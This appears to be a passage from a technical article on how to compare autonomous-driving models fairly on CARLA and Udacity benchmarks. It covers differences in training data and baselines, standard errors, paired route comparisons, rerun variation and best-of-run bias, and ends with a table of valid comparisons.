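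Thinklab-SJTU trained Bench2Drive's best-known baselines, including UniAD and VAD, on only 950 of the official clips. At the full set's average clip length, that is about 140,000 frames, or four hours of driving. Zimmerlin and colleagues collected a fairly similar number for TransFuser++, 198,000 frames, but their expert was PDM-Lite instead of Think2Drive. TransFuser++ also has lidar, while UniAD has only cameras. TransFuser++ leads UniAD by 38 points on Bench2Drive, but the two scores alone can't show how much of the lead comes from its design. TransFuser++'s gain from training on the LEAD expert's data shows that the expert alone can make a large difference.

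Privileged information can also enter during training, through expert feature distillation, in which the network learns to reproduce the expert's internal values as well as its actions. Thinklab-SJTU trained the trajectory-output version of TCP with and without distillation. The driving score was 59.9 with it and 49.3 without it, and the success rate was 30.0% and 20.5%. Neither version received privileged information during the test. The laboratory points out that expert features could be hard to obtain in the real world, so the lower score is more relevant to a team planning to train on human driving.

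### Copied scores and retrained baselines

A baseline's name may refer to more than one model. Thinklab-SJTU lists four versions of TCP, with driving scores of 30.5, 40.7, 49.3 and 59.9. The version called simply "TCP" scored 40.7, but Gerstenecker and colleagues list 59.9 under that name. A new model that scores 65 would lead "TCP" by about 24 points or about 5, depending on which figure its developers copy.

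Copied scores may also come from different tests. Hydra-NeXt's two published scores differ by 8 points because Bench2Drive's rules changed, and some older results depend on a controller that replaced the model's steering. "Town05" can mean Town05 Long or Town05 Short. Town05 Short has 32 routes of only 70 metres, and longer routes tend to lower the driving score. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* reports success rates from Towns 1 and 2, as NoCrash does, but uses its own 78 pairs of starting points and destinations. The CARLA version can also differ. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* used 0.9.10.1, while Fail2Drive extends 0.9.15.

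Teams may also count simulator crashes differently. Thinklab-SJTU scores a route as zero if the model's behaviour crashes CARLA. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report a success rate of 71.23% for SimLingo. That rate matches 156 successes in 219 routes but no whole number of successes in 220, so they may have left out a route. Counting that route as a failure would lower the rate to 70.9%.

A team can avoid some of these problems by running the baseline itself. For Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model on the same routes, using the developers' own trained models where possible. For TCP and UniAD, they used Thinklab-SJTU's versions, trained on Bench2Drive data. This is a fair comparison of the trained systems, but their training data still differ.

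Retraining every model on the same data would allow a comparison of designs if the team tunes each one with equal care, which is hard to guarantee. A poorly tuned baseline can make a new design look much better than it is. Even when two teams trained the same NVIDIA network, they got very different errors on Udacity's road test.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose a model succeeds on a share p of n routes. If the routes were a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of that share, roughly the typical size of its random error, would be

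√(p(1 − p) / n)

A success rate of 70% on Bench2Drive's 220 routes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 220), or 3.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues list success rates of 70.00% for SparseDriveV2 and 69.09% for HiP-AD, which are 154 and 152 routes. If the two models had driven separate samples of routes, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points, nearly five times the gap between their scores.

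The formula treats the routes as independent, but Bench2Drive has five routes for each of its 44 types of scenario. A model that cannot merge may fail all five routes of a merging type. In the extreme case where all five routes of a type always had the same result, the test would contain only 44 independent results, and the standard error for new types of scenario would be 6.9 points. For the same 44 types at new locations, it should be no more than about 3.1 points.

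Comparing models route by route is more sensitive than comparing their totals, because both models face the same easy and difficult routes. Routes that both pass or both fail don't help distinguish them. Suppose model A succeeds on 16 routes where B fails, and B succeeds on 4 where A fails. A's lead is 12 routes, or 5.5 points, which is only 1.2 standard errors when the totals are compared. But if the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the 20 routes where they differ, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about once in 85 comparisons. This calculation requires the result for every route, so teams should publish those results as well as the averages.

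Pairing the results by route cannot show that SparseDriveV2's lead over HiP-AD is more than chance. At best, the models disagreed on exactly two routes and SparseDriveV2 won both. If the models were equally good, one of them would still win both routes half the time.

### Repeated runs and repeated trainings

A model can also get a different score when it drives the same routes again, as happened with NoCrash. More recently, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran several released models on Bench2Drive, and the table compares the resulting driving scores with published ones.

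| Model | Published score | Score when run again | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 87.7 | +2.6 |
| Orion | 77.8 | 75.3 | −2.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 | 87.2 | −2.0 |
| TFv6 | 95 | 94.5 | −0.5 |

SimLingo's success rate also rose, from 67.3% to 71.2%. SparseDriveV2's stayed at 70.0% while its driving score fell, so a stable success rate doesn't mean that other results are stable. Some of these changes may come from differences in software or computers rather than chance. Readers should still expect similar differences between a score in a paper and a score from another laboratory.

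A network starts with random weights and is trained on examples in random order, so training it twice on the same data produces two different drivers, as in the NoCrash experiments. Repeated runs of one trained network can't measure this variation. Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged three runs of each model for Fail2Drive, which reduces the effect of chance in the traffic, but all three runs used the same trained weights and so share any luck from training.

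The effect is easy to calculate. Let σ_t be the standard deviation between trainings and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of one trained model. If a team trains a model m times and runs each version k times, the standard error of its average score is

√(σ_t² / m + σ_r² / (mk))

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between trainings (σ_t) and 2 points between runs of the same trained model (σ_r). Training one model and running it three times gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and a hundred runs would reduce it only to 3.0. Training three models and running each once gives 2.1 points with the same amount of simulation as the three runs of one model, but requires three times as much training.

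Reporting only the best of several training runs also biases the score upward. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With σ_t at 3 points, a team that reports its best of five gains about 3.5 points on average over a team that trains the same model once. Codevilla and colleagues chose their 2019 result on the original CARLA benchmark this way. A fair comparison would use either the average or the best of five for both models.

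### Common comparisons

| Comparison | What must match | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two steering errors on Udacity's road recordings | Unit, error measure and test frames | Which model better predicts one driver's steering |
| A road error and a Udacity simulator error | Both converted to degrees at the front wheels | The physical size of each error, but not which model is better |
| Two steering errors in Udacity's simulator | The same recording, with the same frames removed | Which model better copies that recording |
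| Two lap tests in Udacity's simulator | Track, speed, computer and whether the model trained on that track | Which model stays on an empty road more reliably |
| A Udacity result and a CARLA result | The same trained model, driving in both simulators | Whether its road following carries over |
| Two trained systems on one CARLA test | Routes, simulator version, scoring rules and controller | Which system drives better on that test |
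| Two network designs on one CARLA test | All of the above, plus training data, expert, sensors and tuning effort, with several trainings of each | Which design learns to drive better under those conditions |
| A model with and without one component | Everything except that component, with several trainings of each | The effect of the component |
| Scores from two different CARLA tests | No adjustment makes them equivalent | How each model ranks against others on its own test |
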